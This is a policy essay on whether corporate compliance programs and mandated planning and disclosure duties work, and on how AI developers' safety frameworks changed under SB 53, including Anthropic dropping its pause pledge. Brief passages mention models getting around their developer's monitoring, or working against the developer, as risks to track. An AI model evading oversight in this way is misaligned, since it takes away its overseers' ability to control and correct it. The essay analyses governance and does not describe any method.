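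But the figures do not show that programs fail to prevent crime, because the Commission's data include only companies that were convicted and sentenced. A company whose program worked may never have committed a crime. Others commit crimes but settle without a conviction. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. They may offer a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the case while the company meets certain conditions. These agreements routinely require changes to the company's governance and compliance (Langevoort 2016).

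Suppose 1,000 companies have programs, and 100 of them would commit a crime without one. If the programs halve that number, 50 companies offend. Prosecutors settle with 45 and take five to court, where all five lose the credit because executives were involved. If the programs do nothing, 100 companies offend, prosecutors settle with 95, and five go to court and lose the credit for the same reason. The sentencing statistics are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether the programs prevented 50 crimes or none.

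Grilli and colleagues suggest instead that lacking an effective program may contribute to prosecution. The 89.6% figure is also weak evidence for this. About 70% of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small companies often have no formal program. If 90% of similar companies that were not prosecuted also had no program, then having one made no visible difference to whether a company was prosecuted. The Commission has no such comparison group, and its staff acknowledge that sentencing data cannot fully measure corporate crime.

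### Do companies with programs break the law less?

In 2002, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers compared companies' compliance programs with their workplace safety violations over time, as recorded by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They measured every element in the sentencing guidelines except whether the company had put a specific person in charge. According to Krawiec's account of the study, the elements they measured had no effect on violations.

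The only robust result was that companies with the recommended elements had more willful and repeat violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and her colleagues speculated that some companies were using their programs to hide management's involvement or to reduce their liability for deliberate violations.

New York's attorney general made a similar accusation against Intel, whose compliance program had been considered a national model. Haugh's *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017) describes Intel staff urging colleagues to be careful about what they wrote and to delete messages after reading them. According to the attorney general's complaint, the program's effect was "to school Intel executives in cover-up, rather than compliance". This was an allegation about one company, but it shows how training could make misconduct harder to detect, by teaching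 employees what investigators look for and therefore what not to put in writing.

A more innocent explanation for the safety result is that the violations may have led to the programs. A repeat violation requires an earlier one, and a company that OSHA has already caught has a good reason to set up a program. Following companies over time reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a company with a long-standing safety problem could have both a new program and new violations. McKendall and her colleagues also found more violations at companies with falling profits, so financial pressure may have mattered more than anything in the program.

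An older study by M. Cash Mathews covered more areas of law. Mathews counted the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies brought against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between a company's violations and its code of conduct or how it enforced that code. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the corporation's reputation, or required employees to sign statements of compliance, had more violations. Mathews suggested that executives at law-abiding companies may feel less need to convince others of their good name. Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the guidelines' assumptions, including these two, and none showed that the recommended elements deterred violations.

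Smaller studies of ethics codes are no more encouraging. In 2001, Mark Schwartz published interviews with 57 employees of four large Canadian companies and concluded that codes changed behavior only "on very rare occasions". The employees could not give specific examples of a code changing what they did, and some had never consulted theirs. But an employee who would never take a bribe can truthfully say that the code made no difference to them, even if it deters a colleague. Krawiec acknowledges that many studies finding no effect have the same weaknesses as those finding one, such as relying on self-reports.

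### What managers do with the program

A list of program elements is weak evidence of how a company uses them. In *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) used a survey and archival records to study corporate ethics programs. They distinguish elements that a company builds into its normal operations from elements that it can easily decouple, or keep separate from daily practice. A hotline, for example, can exist for years without affecting any business decisions, though this is less likely if managers lose part of their bonus for ignoring the calls.

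The results generally supported the prediction that outside pressure encourages companies to adopt the elements that are easy to decouple. Commitment from top managers encouraged both these and the elements that are harder to decouple. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a hotline and a code whether a company is sincere, because committed managers set them up too.

The same researchers surveyed America's largest industrial and service corporations. Of the 254 that responded, 98% had some kind of formal ethics policy, but most were only "going through the motions", according to Newswise's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*. If companies with weak programs were less willing to answer, such programs were more common than the survey suggests.

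Treviño and colleagues (1999), in *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*, asked employees at six large American companies what made compliance programs work. Employees reported less unethical and illegal behavior, and more willingness to bring managers bad news, where leaders cared about ethics and the company treated staff fairly, rewarded ethical conduct, and followed its own policies. A culture of unquestioning obedience and a belief that the program existed only to protect top management from blame were among the most harmful factors.

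That belief is close to Krawiec's and Laufer's description of cosmetic compliance, except that here employees were the ones who noticed it. Employees may recognize that a program is cosmetic even when a court does not. If they conclude that it exists to protect executives, they have less reason to report problems through it, and the company loses one of its main ways to detect misconduct.

Weaver and Treviño's *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* compared two ways of presenting an ethics program to staff at a large financial services company. Employees who thought the program was about shared ethical values did better on all seven outcomes linked to it, while those who thought it was about following rules did better on only four. Rules may still help, and a company can emphasize both rules and values.

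The main weakness of these two surveys is that the same people judged the program and its results. An employee who likes the company may say that its leaders are ethical and that colleagues behave well, without knowing much about either. Someone with a grudge may deny both. Answers of either kind would make ethical leadership look more effective than it is. McKendall and her colleagues used violations recorded by a government agency, which is a better measure of conduct, but they could say less about what it was like to work under the programs.

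A much larger sample comes from Australia, where the competition and consumer regulator has encouraged, and sometimes forced, companies to set up compliance systems since 1991. Parker and Nielsen, in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about how far they had done so. The survey measured whether companies put the systems in place, so a company could score well while breaking the law as often as before.

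Later research is somewhat more favorable to formal systems. Companies with certain compliance management systems, which use checklists to assign legal duties and track whether staff carry them out, have fewer violations. But the effects are modest and depend on managers' attitudes and the company's culture. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the system, since careful companies are more likely to adopt one.

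*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review, studied government interventions rather than companies' internal measures. Regulation had mixed effects on companies, while combining several interventions had a small but consistent effect. The evidence was generally poor, and older studies were more likely to find significant effects, possibly because their designs were weaker. If combinations work better, a compliance program might do more alongside inspections and penalties than alone, though the review did not test this directly.

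A better test would randomly choose which companies get a new program, or which get it first, and then inspect all of them equally often. Random choice would help separate the program's effect from the carefulness of companies that adopt one voluntarily. Equal inspections would matter because a program that encourages reporting can reveal more violations even while it reduces the number that occur.

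Companies could run many such tests themselves, for example by giving a new training course to half of their offices. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) argue that companies may rationally choose not to. A test showing that a program does not work leaves an embarrassing record, so managers may prefer to hope that it works. Companies and regulators can then keep investing in programs without learning whether they help, which Garrett and Mitchell call a "compliance trap".

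Some defenders think that asking for proof is a mistake. In *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance*, the compliance lawyer Jeffrey Kaplan expects programs to survive "not so much as a matter of proof but of logic". He quotes another lawyer, Joe Murphy, who answers the question of whether compliance works by asking whether management works. Murphy is right that no large organization can follow complicated laws without assigning the work to someone. That means companies need some way to manage compliance, but it does not show that a given code, course or hotline reduces violations, or that the law should reward a company for having one.

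The evidence is thin, but it favors some parts of a program over others. In the large American studies, codes of conduct and the standard formal elements were not associated with fewer violations. Committed leaders, fair treatment, rewards for ethical conduct and consistency between policy and practice were associated with better conduct, as described by employees. These features are harder for a court or regulator to verify than a code of conduct.

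### From a reward to an obligation

The sentencing guidelines only reward a company for having a compliance program, so a company can decide that a program costs too much and accept the risk of a larger fine. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to have a safety framework. AI laws like this should therefore do much better at getting companies to adopt the required documents.

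Companies may take mandated safety frameworks less seriously than voluntary ones. Some companies that adopt voluntary programs have managers who want them, but a legal duty also brings in companies whose managers do not. Even a strong link between voluntary programs and good conduct might therefore weaken under a mandate. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran's results give reason for concern, because a law is a form of outside pressure and a published framework is easy to keep separate from decisions about releasing models.

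The guidelines also set a standard for the program itself, so a company that perfectly follows a weak program should get no reduction in its fine. The program must have adequate resources, direct access to the board, and suitable rewards and discipline. SB 53 mostly holds a developer to whatever it wrote in its own framework. The law requires the developer to describe its internal governance but does not require any of these features.

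Under the guidelines, a large company also normally loses its credit if a senior executive was willfully ignorant of the crime. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, which leaves more room for the winking that Laufer described.

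## Duties to plan and duties to publish

SB 53 combines a duty to plan with a duty to publish. Governments had long imposed both in other fields. Factories and oil companies have had to plan for dangers, while retailers and listed companies have had to publish statements about their conduct. Researchers have studied the effects of several of these duties, though seldom with a good comparison group.

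### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production process and set its own goals and procedures. The laws did not require specific equipment or a specific reduction, which makes them a good test of management-based regulation.

In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Only some states had planning laws, so she could compare the change in toxic chemical releases at plants with and without a duty to plan. Plants with the duty reduced their releases more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash report that these plants cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

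This is good evidence that a duty to plan can do more than produce paperwork, but it did not come from an experiment. A state where voters are turning against pollution may both pass a planning law and inspect its factories more often, and the inspections would then account for some of the difference. Pounds are also a crude measure of harm, since a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen.

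The gain seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?*, which examined voluntary prevention techniques rather than planning laws, suggests a possible reason. Introducing a technique lowered a plant's releases substantially, but the effect disappeared within four to five years. Continually adopting new techniques lowered releases by 35–50% in the long run. A factory that has fixed its easy problems can meet its planning duty without adopting new techniques, by resubmitting last year's plan with a new date.

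Other studies had similar results. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state prevention programs cut the average plant's yearly releases by 11–15%. The programs combined technical advice, grants and awards with filing fees and fines for not reporting, so this figure does not measure the effect of planning alone. The fees and fines made a difference only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* (Ramirez Harrington) found that plants in states with mandatory planning and reporting adopted more prevention techniques.

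Planning had a good chance of working here. Companies have often paid for the chemicals that escape up their chimneys, so cutting releases can save money. Engineers already knew many of the remedies, such as a different solvent or a tighter seal, and a plant could add up its releases at the end of the year. Bui and Kapon also found that the programs worked better where knowledge spread between plants in the same industry, so some managers probably just hadn't known what was possible.

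Expensive changes are harder to bring about through planning duties. Many participants at a conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought the largest environmental improvements required heavy investment or a markedly different business strategy, and doubted that any planning duty could produce such changes by itself. For an AI developer, holding back a finished model is a change of that size, unlike adding a cheap test.

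### Ontario's surgical checklists

A surgical safety checklist is a short list of checks that an operating team makes together, such as confirming the patient's identity. A 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist reported that after hospitals introduced it, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

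*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the risk of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

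The checklists may still have saved lives. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounts to about 64 lives over three months, though the margin of error runs from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more. But the study makes it very unlikely that the checklist roughly halved deaths in Ontario, as it appeared to do in 2009.

Staff may have ticked the boxes without making the checks. The 98% figure came from the hospitals themselves, which typically had a nurse or other coordinator record whether the team had completed the list. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such reports in an editorial accompanying the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

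At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a mandatory surgical checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for patients whose teams did not. An incomplete checklist is unlikely to have made surgery more dangerous than having no checklist at all. More likely, staff skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already in greater danger. The 77% reduction may therefore also partly reflect differences between patients rather than the effect of the checklist.

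Training may also have mattered. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large effects either trained whole teams extensively or used a much longer set of checks. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational program, but the province did not require formal team training before public reporting began.

The checklist may also never have been as effective as it looked. The early studies mostly compared results before and after its introduction, without a control group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomized trial had yet shown an effect. In 2015, Haugen and colleagues reported one that did. They introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So the checklist can probably help, at least where staff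 introduce it carefully.

Urbach's study had no control group either. Canadians who had led the checklist's introduction objected to the study's method and conclusions in a response that Longwoods published. But surgical results tend to improve over time anyway, so the lack of a control group should have made the checklist look better than it was.

Urbach and colleagues found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, which they assumed were keener on it, did no better than late adopters. This is mildly encouraging for mandates, because the poor result doesn't seem to come mainly from reluctant hospitals that acted only because of the new reporting rule.

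Ontario made hospitals publish a measure of activity, which quickly stopped being informative. Once nearly every hospital reported 98% or more, patients could not use the number to choose between them. An AI developer's statement that it ran every test in its framework has the same weakness, because a rushed test counts the same as a thorough one.

### Plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle

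Companies that plan for very rare disasters have much less to learn from than surgeons, who operate every day and can see which patients recover. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating people after a nuclear meltdown and rebuilding society after a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents". In his view they had no chance of working, but they reassured the public and the organizations that wrote them that somebody was in control.

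Before the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, several organizations had to have plans for a huge oil spill in Prince William Sound. Nobody had dealt with a spill of that size there. According to Clarke, the organizations based their plans on guesses from smaller accidents, where the cleanup had mostly failed. The planners could have met every legal requirement and still produced a useless plan, because nobody knew how to carry it out.

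In 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and released about five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke about BP's apparent failure to plan for such a case. BP did have a regional spill plan, which the government had approved. Associated Press reporters found that the plan named as an expert a professor who had died years before BP filed it. It also listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none live there. Someone had presumably copied them from an Arctic plan.

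Clarke's cases show that fantasy documents exist, but not how common they are, because sociologists usually study plans that failed in famous disasters rather than plans that kept a leak from spreading. Even a poor plan may settle who is in charge and what equipment to buy. Plans do harm when people accept a danger because they believe the plan will work, and Clarke concludes that society would be safer if organizations could admit their limits.

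### Statements about slavery and ethics

A duty to publish can be even weaker than a duty to plan if a company may comply by disclosing that it does nothing. California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, in force since 2012, applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in annual worldwide receipts. They must disclose to what extent, if any, they check their suppliers for slavery and human trafficking. The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement, but it originally let them state that they had taken no steps against slavery.

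*Mandated Social Disclosure* (Birkey, Guidry and colleagues, 2018) studied 105 retailers under the California law. Most published the required disclosure, but the amount of information varied widely, and the researchers judged the response more symbolic than substantive. The retailers' share prices had fallen when the law passed, especially among those with riskier supply chains. Investors apparently expected the law to cost these companies money, but the fall in share prices doesn't show whether the law helped workers.

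In Britain, many companies did not even produce the paperwork. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that two in five were failing to comply and that no company had faced an injunction for it. Monciardini, Bernaz and Andhov (2021) examined the statements of ten large food and tobacco companies and interviewed people in business, government and campaign groups. They concluded that compliance professionals were defining what the vague law meant, and that ineffective structures could come to count as compliance. Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes the same process in another field.

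These studies mostly assess what companies wrote, not how many people escaped forced labour. Nobody has a reliable count of enslaved workers in a retailer's supply chain. A company that looks harder may find more of them, so its statement could read worse than that of a competitor that never looked.

Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, created a similar duty for ethics codes. Listed companies must disclose whether they have a code for their senior financial officers and, if not, explain why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, said codes should vary from company to company.

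Forster, Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *Commonality in Codes of Ethics*, collected codes from S&P 500 companies and a sample of small firms and used software to find shared sentences. They found a lot of common text, and a few codes were essentially identical. Copying does not prove that a company ignores its code, since lawyers have good reasons to reuse legal wording and two companies can sincerely adopt the same rule on conflicts of interest. Forster and colleagues accept shared wording in legal passages but think that a statement of a company's values should be more original. Copying also lets a company produce a code without thinking about its own risks, which defeats much of the purpose of requiring one.

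### Publishing numbers instead of promises

The Toxics Release Inventory, or TRI, requires American factories to report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The federal government puts the figures in a public database, so neighbours, journalists and investors can see which plants release the most.

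Reported releases then fell sharply. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, give a drop of 45% between 1988 and 1995 and credit the TRI, which they think worked by helping the public put pressure on the worst polluters. Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, give a similar figure of 43% for 1988 to 1999, but they found that house prices in Massachusetts hardly responded to the reports. If home buyers ignored the numbers, either the pressure on polluters came from someone else or the TRI was not the main cause of the fall.

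Some of the decline may have happened without any disclosure because of other laws. According to Bui and Kapon, chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of all TRI releases by weight. They list two studies that found strong effects from the TRI and two that found little or none. One of the latter found that the balance between releases at the plant and elsewhere had changed but the total had not.

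Some of the decline may also exist only in the reports. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds and releases 2,000 has to report. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 1,960, it reports nothing. Its actual releases fall by 40 pounds, but the public total falls by 2,000.

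EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), a progress report on research at Harvard, estimates that this effect could account for up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts. The effect could also make rankings unreliable. Sorting the state's plants into four groups by reported releases could produce wrong groupings 45% of the time. This matters for Bennear's result too, because her data came from the same inventory. She checked whether plants that had to plan were reporting fewer chemicals, but that check cannot remove every error in the pounds reported.

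An earlier version of Bui and Kapon's work, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, argues that closer monitoring could make self-reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. A plant that has been underreporting will look worse once it reports honestly, so a rise in reported releases can be a sign that the law is working.

Even so, researchers could test the TRI data. They could find the threshold problem because plants had to report quantities in a common unit. They have no similar way to disprove a retailer's statement that it takes slavery seriously.

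### Which conditions hold for catastrophic AI risk

Four conditions help explain the differences between these duties: a measured outcome, a reader who can act on it, a known remedy, and workers who use the plan. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Duty | Measured outcome | Reader who can act | Known remedy | Workers use the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution-prevention plans | Yes, self-reported | Yes | Often | Probably | Larger falls in releases, probably temporary |
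| Ontario checklists | Deaths and complications, but hospitals had to publish usage | Partly | Probably | Doubtful | No significant improvement |
| Plans for huge oil spills | Only after a spill | Regulators, before a spill | No | Little chance to | Failed in the known cases |
| Slavery statements | No | Rarely | Partly | Unclear | Mostly symbolic |
| Section 406 ethics codes | No | Rarely | Partly | Unclear | Much shared text |
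| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, self-reported | Yes | Often | No plan required | Reported releases fell, cause disputed |

Six cases are too few to tell how much each condition matters, especially since duties that meet one condition tend to meet others too. But the Ontario case suggests that a measurable outcome and a useful remedy are not enough if staff don't use the remedy properly.

Catastrophic AI risk has no direct measure comparable to pounds of pollutants released. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* (2018), part of a report on regulating dangerous industries such as offshore drilling, recommends tracking near misses and other warning signs when disasters are too rare to count. For AI, these might include successful attacks on a model's safeguards or cases where a model got around its developer's monitoring. The National Academies caution that such events may not correlate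 closely enough with the risk of a major accident to serve as enforceable targets. They could still show whether safety is improving or getting worse.

SB 53 produces some information of this kind, but the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary of critical safety incidents. The act's compute threshold could also repeat the Massachusetts problem. As models fall below it, the number of incidents in the public reports could drop while the danger stays the same, even if no developer tries to avoid the law.

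The Attorney General, large corporate customers, investors and other governments, among others, could act on what developers publish, but they have difficulty finding information they can use. A transparency report must summarise the results of a developer's risk assessments, which makes it more useful than a slavery statement, but each developer chooses its own tests. If one developer reports that attackers broke its safeguards in 2% of attempts and another reports 5%, the second may have hired better attackers. A customer could compare the safeguards only if the same attackers had tested both under the same conditions.

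Developers know how to address some dangers better than others. Companies have long protected valuable files from thieves, so a plan to secure model weights resembles a factory's plan to stop leaks, although a determined government may still steal them. Developers can also restrict who uses a model that could help make a biological weapon. Nobody has comparable experience of regaining control over a highly capable model that is working against its developer, so a framework with a confident plan for doing so is close to one of Clarke's fantasy documents.

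A developer can often avoid an emergency by not releasing a model or by stopping its training, an option an oil company doesn't have after a spill. This remedy is well understood but expensive. A framework that states which results would make the company stop is therefore more useful than one that describes at length how the company would respond to a disaster.

Whether staff use the plan is the hardest condition to judge from a published document. Developers write their own frameworks, so the people who run the tests may have had more say in them than Ontario's surgeons had in a standard checklist. But they may also face more pressure to finish by a launch date. According to the National Academies, British offshore safety inspectors check whether plans are used by spending days with workers and managers and watching what they do.

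## What AI companies wrote once frameworks became compulsory

Outsiders can read a company's safety framework but can rarely see whether staff use it. Some companies now publish one framework for regulators and another that they call voluntary. Comparing the two, and older versions with newer ones, gives a fair idea of how the laws have affected companies' promises.

### How much companies promised before the laws

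Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the research group SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

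A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. For example, if there were only two criteria and one company scored 80% and 0% while another scored 0% and 60%, they would average 40% and 30%, but a company that matched the better score on each criterion would average 70%. The 51% score suggests that companies could promise much more without inventing new practices, though it doesn't show that one company could manage every practice at once.

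The gap is widest in governance, where a company that adopted the best practices of all the others would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. Other industries have had both for decades. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 28%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

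These scores measure written commitments, not conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework can outscore a careful one with a vague framework. The criteria also give more weight to whether a commitment exists than to how good it is, and the benchmark comes from industries much older than frontier AI. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it should.

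The written commitments matter under a law like SB 53, though, because they are what the state can enforce. Stelling and her colleagues found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

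### One document for the regulator, another for the company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices that the law would formalise. But on 19 December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than using that policy as its legal framework. It was the first major developer to explain how it would comply (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). In its announcement, Anthropic called the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy".

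OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

California can fine Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework, but not simply for breaking its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. Lying about the policy might still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

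The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thinks Anthropic used the division to minimise its obligations. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy. She writes that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that it was designed to be easy to pass.

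Some matching passages make it possible to test this charge. Several come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced individual commitments through successive versions of the frameworks.

| Subject | Voluntary policy | Legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Security checks at Anthropic | Version 2.2 expected "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls" | "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness" |
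| Announcing changes at Anthropic | Publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" | Publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update |
| Risky models at OpenAI | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them | "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" |
| Outside experts at OpenAI | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |

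The security passages partly support Gallagher. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promised only to develop plans for audits, which it "expected" to include checking that each security control in a sample worked. The compliance framework leaves the method of review open, so a much lighter review might satisfy it. But at least for security, the framework does contain binding safeguards, because it states that independent reviews take place, and Anthropic would be in breach if there were none.

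The voluntary policy is stricter about announcing changes than Anthropic's legal document, which allows the same 30 days as SB 53 but adds a changelog that the act doesn't require. Zhu found that the changelog listed four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can't check Anthropic's account of the changes against the old texts.

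OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is stricter on paper than its Preparedness Framework, because its rule on risky models has no exception for when competitors act recklessly. But the rule applies only if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which OpenAI defines. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which would be hard for the Attorney General to prove wrong.

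OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes dangerous abilities much more exactly than the safeguards they require. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. But the framework doesn't list the safeguards OpenAI must then apply, and only commits the company to tailor them "as appropriate". Gallagher describes the Anthropic document in very similar terms. Still, OpenAI's framework was specific enough for critics to argue, in early 2026, that the company had skipped a safeguard it required.

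The legal text is more specific about protecting model weights. OpenAI commits to encrypting them in storage and in transit, logging access and requiring several people to approve it, all of which an inspector could check.

The legal documents also cover some dangers that the voluntary ones leave out. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which appear in the 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". But this framework applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, including their compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework can apply to smaller models too.

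The companies have a reasonable explanation for keeping two documents. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. A single document would have to cover both definitions and a European one, and Anthropic wanted to keep its policy focused on the gravest risks.

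This explains why there are two documents, but not why the promises in the legal one are less exact. Krawiec's observation about lawyers may explain that. A lawyer drafting an enforceable text has good reason to write promises that the company can't easily break, even if its engineers intend to do much more. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and determines which are required. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the voluntary policy, and the board approves them.

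Gallagher is therefore right that the legal texts are vaguer about safeguards, but on some points they are no weaker, and some of what they contain is binding and easy to check.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever its safety measures fell behind. For several years, this was the best-known promise in any framework. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

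Anthropic said that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on, it argued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore divided its old commitments into measures it would take regardless of what others did and recommendations for the whole industry.

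Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to roughly double the pace of AI progress. One is when Anthropic is clearly in the lead, and the other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic's argument is about exactly this situation, but the public might also most want somebody to stop in it.

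Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the second version, from October 2024, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Zhu found that this version had also replaced the original wording about pausing with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", a change its changelog did not mention.

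In version 3.0, Anthropic also committed to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy led to "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models did not have the abilities in question. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic could face a ruinous slowdown, so the staff who judged the evidence had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

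A judgement Anthropic made two weeks before the rewrite shows how such pressure could matter. The company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is this unclear, honest people can reach either answer, and if one would be much more burdensome for the company, that may influence which they choose. Coglianese and Lazer's model similarly implies that a company that must act on what it finds has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

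Critics reply that removing the consequence is the wrong remedy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic now commits to safety only if it is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". Gallagher argues that the pressure was a predictable result of letting companies write their own rules and judge their own performance. She thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

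The critics have the better argument if the worry is biased judgement, because Anthropic could have kept the threshold and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed it. But this would not have solved the problem of competitors, because an outside body that correctly told Anthropic to stop would have had no power over other companies.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will not have the same effect. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation of the whole industry. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked governments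 to require catastrophic-risk testing and external evaluators.

SB 53 did not prevent the change. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised the law for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". About two months later, it publicly dropped its most famous commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law did not cover. Even if Anthropic had made that policy its legal framework, SB 53 would probably not have prevented the change, because it would have required only a published justification, which Anthropic gave at length.

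### Should the law prescribe what companies promise?

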